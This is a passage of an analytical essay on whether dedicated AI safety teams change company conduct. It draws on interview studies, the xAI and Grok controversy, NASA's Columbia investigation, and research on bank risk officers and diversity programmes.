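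| Study | Evidence | How the researchers found people |
|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 interviews at 19 organisations | Recommendations from other interviewees |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviews, and about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars | Messages to more than 150 people |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 interviews at 8 companies | LinkedIn, personal networks, online groups and recommendations |
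| Smith and colleagues | 25 interviews, and a survey of 303 people in product-related jobs | A call circulated by a large technology company, and a paid survey site |

Ali and colleagues interviewed ethics staff, who mostly described product teams as agreeable. The teams said they were happy to help but often didn't, for reasons that had little to do with deceit.

One reason was that nobody had defined the ethics team's job. An interviewee from one such team told Ahlawat and colleagues that it had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to search the company for products to work on. Product staff were also unsure what was wanted from them. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a problem for them or their team.

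Deadlines also limited the influence of ethics staff. Product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before launching it, when only small changes were still possible. A product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended heavily on shipping products. This gives even managers who aren't hostile to safety a reason to put off a review that might take a month.

Ethics staff also had to persuade people because they couldn't give them orders. One told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another tried to find out who was influential in a team before presenting results to it. This takes time, and a reorganisation can waste all of it. An intern in the same study had three bosses in three months.

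The standard of proof could be impossibly high. The intern's job was to show that features which slowed users down would make the platform more responsible. To convince managers, his team had to prove that the company would lose more money without these features than with them. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

Some product managers at larger companies assumed that other teams were dealing with responsible AI. One told Smith and colleagues, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". This closely matches what Meyer and Rowan meant by confidence and good faith. Earlier studies had found that engineers and designers looked to product managers for ethical decisions, but the product managers in this study looked to more senior managers. If everyone assumes that someone else is responsible, having a safety team could even make other staff less careful.

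Ahlawat and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of means–ends decoupling. Their interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. One joined work on an important product three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so an outsider checking its policies would probably have been impressed.

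A product manager who worked on fairness told the same researchers that there was "virtually no way" to get work done if it would noticeably harm the product and the law was unlikely to require it soon. If that is accurate, the company had staff working on fairness but wouldn't accept noticeable harm to its product for the sake of fairness without legal pressure.

The interviews also weaken one argument for treating safety teams as credible signals, which is that an uncommitted firm would fear angry resignations. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. They concealed his name and his employer's, so although the company may have lost a good employee, its reputation didn't suffer. Many other people refused to be interviewed, some because of confidentiality agreements.

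### How far the interviews support the argument

The people who agreed to talk may not be typical. People with a grievance have more reason to talk to a researcher than people whose jobs are going well, which would make the findings too negative. But those with the worst experiences may also have signed the strictest agreements not to speak, which would make the findings too positive. The interviews don't show which effect is larger. Smith and colleagues had funding from Google and found some interviewees through a technology company, although they promised that the company wouldn't see the data.

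Frustration is also a poor measure of influence. If one team raises 20 serious concerns and gets its way on five, while another raises five minor ones and gets its way on all of them, the first team will probably complain more, though it has changed at least as much. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about a similarly mixed outcome on a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it considered the feature an important selling point, but it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The scientist could fairly describe that as a defeat or a partial success.

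Contented staff may also be a misleading sign of a firm's commitment to safety. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff dropped or narrowed requests that they expected product teams to reject. A team that asks for very little could have nearly all its requests accepted without making much difference.

Safety reviewers can influence products without knowing it. Product teams that knew a review was coming had to think about possible harms beforehand. If a team abandons a bad idea because it expects an objection, the reviewers never hear about it. Many of the interviewees also admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so they weren't well placed to judge their own effect.

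The survey by Smith and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that companies simply ignore their policies. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The paper describes this as "fourteen times more likely", which overstates the difference. If 3% of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 30% of people with a policy did, or ten times as many. The answers were also self-reported, and a company that already does the testing may be more likely to write a policy about it. Even so, the result fits badly with widespread policy–practice decoupling. It has no bearing on means–ends decoupling, because the survey didn't cover whether the testing changed any products.

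None of the four studies compared the products of companies with and without ethics teams. Researchers have made such comparisons in other industries, using statistical data on many firms. The interviews can show how a team comes to have little influence, but not how often this happens or how much worse the products would have been without the team.

It's also unclear how well the findings apply to companies that build the most capable AI models. All eight companies Ahlawat and colleagues covered were mainly enterprise software or social media businesses, and much of the work concerned fairness and harmful content. A team that tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon is examining the company's most important product. The team might therefore get more attention from senior managers, or it might meet more resistance because a delay would cost much more.

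People can also apply the institutional account to almost any team. If a team has no power, a sceptic can call it symbolic, and if it has some, the sceptic can say that the company allowed it just enough to look convincing. Testing the account would require cases that it makes unlikely, such as a company that ran a safety team for years without telling anyone outside it, since that team couldn't be there to impress outsiders.

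### How a symbolic team can gain power

Even if a company creates a safety team for appearances, the team may gain some power over time, because the company has to hire people for it and many of them will want to do actual safety work.

Meyer and Rowan's own theory suggests how a safety team created for show could gain real influence. They note that a unit becomes more powerful inside an organisation when it does well by outside measures, such as prizes and prestige. A company that hires a famous researcher to impress the public would be embarrassed if that researcher resigned, which gives the researcher leverage when asking for computing power or a delay.

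Ali and colleagues describe ethics staff as "ethics entrepreneurs", people who build alliances inside a company to change how it works. This work can start before the company has a team. Of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 volunteered for responsible-AI work outside their official jobs. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. One interviewee sent important colleagues screenshots of bad algorithmic results to win support.

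Ahlawat and colleagues heard that some reviews were optional at first, and ethics staff had to ask product teams to take part. The staff improved the process while product teams got used to it, and senior managers eventually made it compulsory. At companies with established procedures, senior leaders sometimes read the resulting documents closely enough to question whether a product team had picked its most flattering data, which makes those reviews hard to dismiss as ceremonial.

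Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had more control over products when a scandal broke or an election was near. The extra authority was temporary, but some of its effects lasted. One engineer's team developed a way to distinguish between types of sensitive content during high-risk periods, and this grew into a broader project.

But teams seem to gain power mostly where their aims overlap with the company's other interests, such as obeying the law. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it didn't matter how many executives were unhappy about it. Relying on the law also narrowed what teams worked on, and some interviewees complained that compliance had displaced their work on explaining AI decisions to users. Like a team that stops a chatbot from inventing legal cases, a team with this kind of power may do a lot of good without being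 much evidence that the company is committed to safety.

A team's age may be more informative than its size, since alliances and compulsory reviews take time to build. A team that has kept its leaders for four years has had more chance to gain real influence than one of the same size announced last month. That influence is fragile, though, because much of it depends on personal relationships and the support of particular executives. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off. A reorganisation can do similar damage without layoffs if the new managers have never worked with the safety staff and see no reason to wait for their results.

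## The argument that safety needs no separate department

If a safety team's influence depends on alliances that one reorganisation can undo, a firm might do better to make safety part of every engineer's job. Supporters of this view think a separate unit mostly distances safety work from the product and causes delays, because its staff know less about the product than the people building it and often see it only when it is nearly finished. If they are right, outsiders should not count the lack of a safety team against a company.

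Elon Musk used this argument to defend his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in February 2026, after former employees told reporters that its safety team was gone. He replied on X, his social network, that "everyone's job is safety" and "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that his car company, Tesla, and his rocket company, SpaceX, had no safety teams and made the safest car and the safest rocket.

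### Building safety in

Engineers have had a similar argument about quality for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who influenced Japanese manufacturing, told managers in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) to stop depending on mass inspection and build quality into the product. An inspector finds a defect only after the company has paid to make it. Workers who expect an inspector to catch their mistakes also have less reason to prevent them, much like the product managers who left responsible AI to another team. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem can pull a cord without asking another department, and the line stops if nobody fixes the problem in time.

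The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz made the same case for safety. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974, he argued that plants should keep smaller amounts of dangerous material on site. His slogan was "What you don't have, can't leak." An AI developer can similarly keep hazardous material out of a model's training data. The people who assemble the data have to do this, because a safety team that first sees the finished model gets involved too late.

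But Deming made an exception for products in which faults are both unavoidable and intolerable. One of his examples was complicated integrated circuits, whose makers can only sort the good ones from the bad afterwards. Large AI models have the same problem, because developers don't specify a model's abilities one by one. They have to train it and then test what it can do. However much safety a company builds in, someone still has to examine the finished model, and someone has to be able to withhold it. Engineers on the product team could do both if the company gives them the time and authority.

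### Tesla and SpaceX as examples

Musk's companies are weak evidence for his view, because Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and SpaceX employs flight-safety and mission-assurance staff. He may have meant the narrower claim that neither company has a central department that approves designs.

Their safety records are also hard to interpret. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, examined the claim that Tesla's driver-assistance software is "10X safer". Tesla's public data compare crashes per mile with the software on against the American average. Drivers use the software mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and Teslas are newer than most cars. The figures would therefore look good even if the software made no difference. (This is a criticism of the data on driver assistance. It leaves open how well the car protects people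 in a crash, which is another thing "safest car" could mean.)

SpaceX's safety record depends on whose safety one counts. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among its workers, including one death, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Some employees blamed a lax safety culture, while SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains staff extensively. A company could be careful about its rockets but not its workers, so "everyone's job is safety" might be true of only some dangers.

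Tesla and SpaceX also answer to outside safety specialists. American regulators can force Tesla to recall cars. NASA, which has its own safety organisation, certified SpaceX's Dragon capsule before using it for regular flights with astronauts. A separate safety department therefore did check the work of SpaceX's engineers, but it belonged to their customer. By contrast, xAI could release Grok without certification from any agency.

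### What happened at xAI

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told the reporters that xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team was supposed to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A few senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

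Someone who believes in integration wouldn't object to a safety team of three, but would ask what the other employees were doing about safety. xAI at first built one precaution into ordinary work, an approach close to what Kletz recommended. It advised people on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data so that the chatbot wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, the company had changed that rule. One person who worked with the image generator heard that it was fine to label AI-made nudes, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone.

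Musk was meanwhile promoting a new measure of success called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot. Engineers tend to work on what their boss measures, so Musk's engineers probably learned more about their priorities from this metric than they would have from any general statement about safety.

In December 2025, xAI made Grok's image-editing tools available to anyone with an X account, and people used them to make sexualised pictures of real women and of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) reports that French authorities searched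 X's Paris offices on 3 February.

Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixed the bug immediately whenever someone hacked its prompts to get round this. Grok limited image generation to paying users. X then announced that it would block images of real people in revealing clothing where such images were illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. However, Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the app. xAI also began recruiting for its safety team a few weeks before Musk dismissed such teams as fake.

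For months, xAI's managers had heard warnings that the company's tools might produce illegal images, but they released the tools anyway. Average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. Outsiders rarely see a company's safety and growth conflict so openly.

In February, two former employees described xAI's internal controls in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), published by The Verge. One said that the company had let its safety team go and that little review remained beyond basic filters for things like child abuse material. He also said that many decisions about what to release were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that engineers sent their work straight to users, for a long time without any human review. "You survive by shutting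 up and doing what Elon wants," he said. Factory workers who felt that way would probably not pull Toyota's cord.

The organisation chart Musk published had four product areas and no safety team. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that he attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution". His reply about everyone's job didn't address the claim that engineers released work without review. In March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), he conceded that xAI "was not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it, though he was referring to the whole company, not safety in particular.

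In June, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX, which had by then taken it over. Kim had joined in 2024 and soon took a leadership position. He alleges that he repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on the subject. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) gives a similar account of the complaint. The companies had not responded when Reuters published its story. Kim has an interest in the outcome, since he is seeking damages and now leads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers.

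If safety is everyone's job, as Musk says, an engineer who complains about missing tests is doing his job. Kim alleges that xAI fired him for such a complaint. If it did, his colleagues had good reason to conclude that safety wasn't part of their jobs.

### What one company can show

xAI had almost no safety team and, if its former employees are right, very little safety work going on elsewhere. It therefore can't show how a company would fare if it had no team but its engineers took safety seriously. To test the integration argument properly, one would need a company like that, and preferably several, to compare with similar companies that have teams.

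It's also unclear how much harm losing the team did. One of Field's sources partly blamed it for Grok's turn to sexual content. But Siddiqui and colleagues date that turn to the spring and summer of 2025, when the small AI safety team still existed and the three senior leaders had not yet announced their departures. Managers may have wanted a less restricted product and then lost interest in the people who objected to it. In that case, the team's disappearance would be a symptom of low commitment, and restoring the team wouldn't have fixed much.

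X had separate safety teams throughout. They repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, and management ignored them. This fits Musk's description of departments with no power fairly well, although as the owner he could have given them power. The same staff had trouble working out which xAI team to contact about their concerns, and a safety department there would at least have given them somewhere to send warnings.

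Most of the evidence about how xAI works internally comes from people who have left, many of them anonymous, and the two people who spoke to The Verge don't quite agree about whether any safeguards remained. The evidence about the product is better. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok through its app, website and X account for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". An outsider can be fairly confident that xAI released an unsafe product, but much less sure which organisational failure was responsible.

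### NASA and the case for independence

Even a company with conscientious engineers might need a separate check on their work. Suppose the engineers overlook one dangerous flaw in ten, and reviewers also overlook one in ten. If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both. But if the reviewers rely on the engineers' own analysis and miss the same flaws, one in ten still gets through. Reviewers may also keep quiet about a flaw they notice if the engineers' boss controls their budget.

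The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down. Later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. NASA's safety staff attended the relevant meetings but mostly went along with other people's analysis.

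The board thought funding was part of the reason. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created an office at headquarters, but by 2003 it mainly set policy and gave advice. The safety staff who worked on the shuttle got most of their money from the shuttle programme, so a programme manager who was behind schedule was paying people who might delay him further. The board said this arrangement hampered their independence.

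The board recommended that headquarters take direct control of the shuttle's safety staff and that their funding come from outside the programme. It also wanted a separate technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, to decide any exceptions to engineering requirements.

Musk could find some support in the board's report. NASA had a large safety organisation, but it didn't prevent the loss of Columbia. The board complained that NASA had separated system safety engineering, which looks for dangers in how the parts of a design work together, from mainstream engineering and left it too weak to affect designs. But the board concluded that safety staff needed *more* independent funding and authority. That is compatible with integrating their daily work, because a safety engineer can work with the designers every day while someone outside the project pays her and decides whether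 to promote her.

*X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) describes Ba as having led both research and safety at xAI, a combination that OpenAI also chose when it merged the two in July 2026. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba disregarded this, whereas one of the former employees who spoke to The Verge blamed Musk. Whoever is right, nobody with a separate budget and goals seems to have been able to insist on the tests.

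The shuttle's later history doesn't show that the board's remedy worked. By the time the board reported, the shuttle had flown 113 times, with two fatal losses. It flew another 22 times without one before NASA retired it in 2011. At the old rate of loss, the chance of 22 safe flights was about two in three, so this record would be unsurprising even if nothing had improved. The same caution applies to SpaceX's crewed flights, since the shuttle flew 24 missions safely before Challenger.

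Musk later said, in July 2026, that rival companies should review the most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). This needn't contradict his remarks about safety departments, because a company could leave safety to its engineers and get an independent check from outside. A rival wouldn't depend on the developer for its budget, but it would have reasons to delay a competitor's product, or to review it leniently in the hope of similar treatment.

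### Telling integration from neglect

A company that has made safety part of everyone's work and a company that has neglected it can publish the same organisation chart. To tell them apart, an outsider would need evidence that is hard to produce without doing safety work.

A company without a separate safety department should still have a named owner for each serious risk. If an image tool could produce child abuse material, the company should be able to say who on the image team is responsible for preventing that, and whether that person can switch the tool off. Outsiders can test this by reporting a problem and seeing who answers. xAI did badly on this test in January 2026. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement days after the first reports, and the "apology" then circulating was text that a user had asked Grok to generate.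 Naming an owner isn't enough if that person's bonus depends on how long people use the product, because they then have the same kind of conflict of interest as the shuttle manager.

An outsider should also look for tests that can block a release. The company would have to say beforehand which results would block one, because managers who have already seen a result can usually find a reason to call it acceptable. It could also publish a record of the releases it delayed or cut back. If a company has never delayed a release, its tests are probably too easy or its managers ignore them, though it may build very safe models. Former employees can help, since even a junior engineer knows whether she could send new code to users before it had passed a safety test.

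Published results are the easiest of these to check. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A useful report would include the bad results and enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests and compare their figures with the company's. If engineers test for safety as part of their ordinary work, they already have the results, and publishing them should take little extra effort. So if a company claims safety is everyone's job, a missing report is a worse sign than a missing department.

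## Whether dedicated units change conduct: evidence from banks and other employers

Firms with a dedicated safety unit should behave no better than firms without one if safety works just as well when it is everyone's job, or if safety teams are mainly for show. Researchers can test this prediction in older industries, where hundreds of firms have appointed people to control financial risk or discrimination, and where public records show what the firms did next.

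Banks are probably the closest comparison to AI companies. Their traders and lenders make money by taking risks, and a rare loss can ruin people who never did business with the bank. In the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, many large American banks appointed a chief risk officer, an executive who measures the whole bank's risks and tries to keep them within agreed limits. The crisis then showed which banks had taken too much risk.

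### Risk officers and losses in the crisis

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected both whether a bank had a risk officer and how much power the officer had, including whether she was a senior executive and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. The main outcome was tail risk, or how badly a bank's shares did on their worst days.

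Banks that scored higher before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores also went on to have lower tail risk.

In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) followed banks from 2000 to 2008 using fixed effects, a method that compares each bank with itself in other years. This removes the influence of anything about the bank that stays the same, such as a cautious tradition. Banks took less risk in the years when their controls were stronger. But the method can't remove the influence of things that change, such as a new chief executive who strengthens the controls and cuts risky lending.

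*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how 372 American banks were organised in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. About one bank in eight had a risk officer on its executive board. Shares lost about 38% of their value both at those banks and at the others.

Among 85 of the larger banks, those whose risk officer reported to the board of directors did 24 percentage points better than the rest, and those whose officer reported to the chief executive did 28 points worse, after adjusting for differences such as size and capital. The researchers' explanation is that a chief executive who wants growth has reason to play down the warnings of someone whose job is to restrain it.

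These very large effects come from very few banks. Seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive. Within the usual margin of error, the effect could be anywhere from about 7 to 41 points for the first group and from almost nothing to 55 points for the second. The model also has 16 explanatory variables for only 85 banks, so one or two unusual banks could have changed the result a lot.

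They also looked at risk committees, which are groups of directors who oversee a bank's risks. Having such a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, and each meeting it held in a year with returns about 5 points higher. Taken literally, these estimates imply that banks with a committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met at least seven times a year. The average committee met about four times. The exact threshold is unreliable, but the result suggests that outsiders could learn little from a committee's existence unless they also knew how often it met.

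Banks with more independent directors, or more directors with a background in finance, had similar or worse returns in the crisis, although both are usual marks of good governance. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed for higher profits before the crisis and accepted the risks that came with them. They add that a powerful risk officer may cost a bank some profit in ordinary years. Commitment here means giving up that profit, and shareholders may not value it until something goes wrong.

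### When risk officers went with more risk

By contrast, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), which followed 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010, found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex kinds of derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Regulators had introduced policies to limit risk-taking, so this was nearly the opposite of what they wanted.

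One of the study's two suggested explanations is that the risk officers had their own professional agenda, which was to earn as much as possible for a given amount of risk. According to the American Sociological Association's summary, they came to see a bank's safety cushion as waste and used derivatives to raise risk to the limit the rules allowed. Pernell describes their reasoning this way: "The thinking was that this margin for error didn't serve shareholders."

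The other explanation is what psychologists call "moral licensing", people's tendency to behave worse after doing something that makes them feel good about themselves. In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, participants who had been given a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. Pernell and her colleagues argue that a bank's appointment of a risk officer can similarly license its trading desk managers, who feel that the bank has dealt with risk and police their own trades less.

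Suppose a bank's traders propose 100 reckless trades a year and their managers stop 50. The bank appoints a risk officer, and the managers relax and stop only 20. The other 80 reach the officer, who knows less about each trade and stops 25. The bank now makes 55 reckless trades instead of 50, even though the officer is competent and works hard. She would have had to stop 30 to make up for the managers being less vigilant.

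According to the University of Toronto's account of the study, other managers took the new post as a sign that someone else was already handling risk, so they had less reason to watch it themselves. This can happen without anyone feeling virtuous. The product manager who thought colleagues had already approved an AI feature made the same assumption.

The evidence for licensing is indirect, because researchers can observe a bank's derivatives holdings but not its managers' reasoning. Holdings would rise under either explanation, but the remedies differ. A bank could hire a more cautious officer if the officers' agenda caused the rise, but if licensing caused it, even a cautious officer could make things worse. A third possibility is that banks planning to expand in derivatives appointed a risk officer first.

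Other research suggests that oversight can make people more careful. *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) cites laboratory experiments in which people showed less bias in assigning jobs when they knew that the experimenters would review their decisions. The difference may be that these people expected someone to examine their own choices. A trading manager who knows only that the bank has a risk officer has much less reason to be careful.

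| Study | Banks and years | What the researchers recorded about risk management | What went with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Large bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | A score for strength and independence | Lower tail risk |
| Aebi and colleagues | 372 banks, 85 with details of reporting, 2006–2008 | The officer's seat on the executive board, and whom the officer reported to | No difference for the seat, large differences for reporting |
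| Pernell and colleagues | 157 large banks, 1995–2010 | The appointment of an officer | More new derivatives |

The results conflict less than they seem to. The study that found harm measured whether a bank had appointed an officer, while the one that found the clearest benefit measured how strong the bank's risk management was. A weak officer could reassure colleagues without restraining them, which would be worse than having no officer. This interpretation would fit all three studies, but none of them established it. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a bank can use derivatives to reduce its risk as well as to increase it.

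Ellul (2015) reviews this research in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* and gives an example of an officer without real power. David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to warn senior managers about the risks of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit. He was right about the risks, but the senior managers bought the loans anyway. Freddie Mac's organisation chart would still have shown an outsider that someone was responsible for risk.

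A later study of American banks, *Risk governance*, examined whether boards set and used a "risk appetite", an explicit statement of how much risk the bank is willing to take. Banks that adopted such practices later performed better. This again suggests that outsiders should look at what directors do about risk, which they can't learn from a list of posts.

### Assigned responsibility at 708 workplaces

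The study by Kalev and colleagues is larger than any of the bank studies and supports dedicated units more strongly. They examined which diversity programmes bring more women and black people into management. American employers above a certain size must report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government every year. The researchers combined these reports with a survey on when each employer had adopted seven common programmes. The data cover 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data per workplace. They used fixed effects, so they too compared each workplace with itself over time.

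Three of the programmes made someone responsible for results: affirmative action plans, which set yearly goals and put an officer in charge of them; diversity committees, which brought together people from several departments; and full-time diversity staff. The other programmes tried to change managers' attitudes through training and performance reviews, or to help women and minority employees through networking and mentoring.

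| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | no clear change | +24% | no clear change |
| Networking | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Reviews of managers' record on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |
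| Diversity training for managers | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |

The figures are changes in the odds that a manager belongs to each group, after adjusting for other influences. Only committees and full-time staff were associated with clear gains for all three groups. Training and mentoring also worked better for some groups at workplaces where someone was responsible for results.

This is evidence against the argument that a goal needs no dedicated department. Kalev and colleagues had expected little from diversity efforts that were "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility", because busy managers would put production targets first. Musk's "everyone's job is safety" describes a very similar arrangement. The results are also evidence against the view that such units are purely for show. Kalev and colleagues accept that many employers adopt diversity measures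 for appearances or to protect themselves in court, but some of the measures were still associated with better results.

The improvements were small in absolute terms. A diversity committee raised the share of managers who were black women by almost 30%, but only from 1.4% to 1.8%. The reports also put nearly all managers in one category, so they can't show whether anyone rose beyond the lowest rank of management.

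Employers' visible efforts could easily have misled outsiders. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces offered diversity training, which achieved very little on its own, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff. Early adopters got no better results from a programme than late adopters, so setting up a unit early wasn't a sign that an employer would get more out of it.

The main weakness is that employers chose whether to adopt these programmes. An employer facing a lawsuit might hire diversity staff and promote more women at the same time, making the staff appear responsible for the lawsuit's effect. Lawsuits did seem to have an effect, as they were associated with 15% higher odds for white women. The researchers controlled for earlier lawsuits and tested whether something else in the two or three years before adoption could explain the gains. They also repeated the analysis using only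 employers that adopted each programme at some point. The main results held, which makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Some of the gains might also be the new diversity managers themselves. The average workplace had about 700 employees, roughly 87 of them managers. Appointing diversity staff was associated with a rise from 1.4% to 1.6% in the share of managers who were black women, which is about a sixth of one manager per workplace. If one in six of these workplaces hired a black woman for the new post and reported her as a manager, that would account for the whole rise. It wouldn't explain the larger increase associated with diversity committees, which need no new staff.

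### Sustainability officers and workplace injuries

Companies appoint chief sustainability officers, like AI safety staff, partly to answer public criticism. Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief Sustainability Officers and Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility*, studied S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014. Companies with such an officer in top management did more that outsiders considered socially responsible and less that they considered irresponsible. The link was stronger for irresponsible conduct.

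This kind of study relies on outsiders' ratings, and a sustainability officer can improve a company's rating by describing its good deeds more fully, without changing what it does. An oil spill or a bribery case is harder to hide, so the result for irresponsible acts is more convincing. As with the diversity programmes, the companies also chose whether to appoint an officer, and those that did may already have been trying to behave better.

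Workplace injuries are harder to fake than ratings, but comparing injuries across companies doesn't show whether their own safety staff do any good, because dangerous workplaces need more safety staff. A steelworks will have more of them than an insurance office, and more injuries too. The strongest evidence on injuries concerns outside inspectors, because a government can choose at random whom to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries*, compared workplaces that California's safety regulator had picked at random with similar ones it could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. No one assigns safety departments to companies at random, so researchers who study them have to use less reliable comparisons.

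### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies often set up a unit after a scandal, which can make a useful unit look harmful. Suppose that, without a unit, 50 careless firms would each have ten harmful incidents a year and 50 careful firms would each have five. A unit prevents a fifth of a firm's incidents. Because careless firms have more scandals, 40 of them have set up a unit, compared with 10 of the careful firms. Firms with a unit then average 7.2 incidents a year, while firms without one average 6.

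| Kind of firm | Firms with a unit | Incidents at each | Firms without a unit | Incidents at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 40 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Careful | 10 | 4 | 40 | 5 |
| All firms | 50 | 7.2 on average | 50 | 6 on average |

Every unit in the example reduces incidents, but firms with a unit still have 20% more incidents than firms without one. A researcher who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that units do harm. Comparing careless firms with each other and careful firms with each other would avoid this mistake, but in real data firms are not labelled as careless or careful.

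Comparing a firm before and after it sets up a unit can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose a firm averages 10 incidents a year, but the number varies between 5 and 15 by luck. It is most likely to set up a unit after a year with 15 incidents. The next year's total will probably be closer to 10 even if the unit is useless, so the unit will appear to have prevented about five incidents.

Good management can also make a useless unit look effective. A careful chief executive may set up a risk department, refuse reckless deals, and dismiss people who cut corners. The company will then have a good record, but the record might have been just as good without the department.

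Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of selection at banks, and report in an appendix that banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks and didn't strengthen it noticeably more in later years. So risky banks weren't building up their controls as the careless firms in the example did. But the finding makes the problem of good management harder to dismiss, because some lasting feature of a bank may have led it both to take large risks and to keep its risk managers weak. Aebi and colleagues similarly found that banks whose shares did badly in a financial crisis in 1998 tended to do badly again ten years later. Ellul says in his review that only a natural experiment could settle what causes what, and that banks' limited disclosure makes the question harder to study.

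In the United States, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required banks above a certain size to have a risk committee, and still larger ones to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had them, while others had to create them. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used this difference to separate the effect of having these structures from the effect of choosing to have them. It found no sign that either requirement reduced banks' risk. One possible reason, which the paper raises at the outset, is that banks might comply while treating the requirement as a nuisance.

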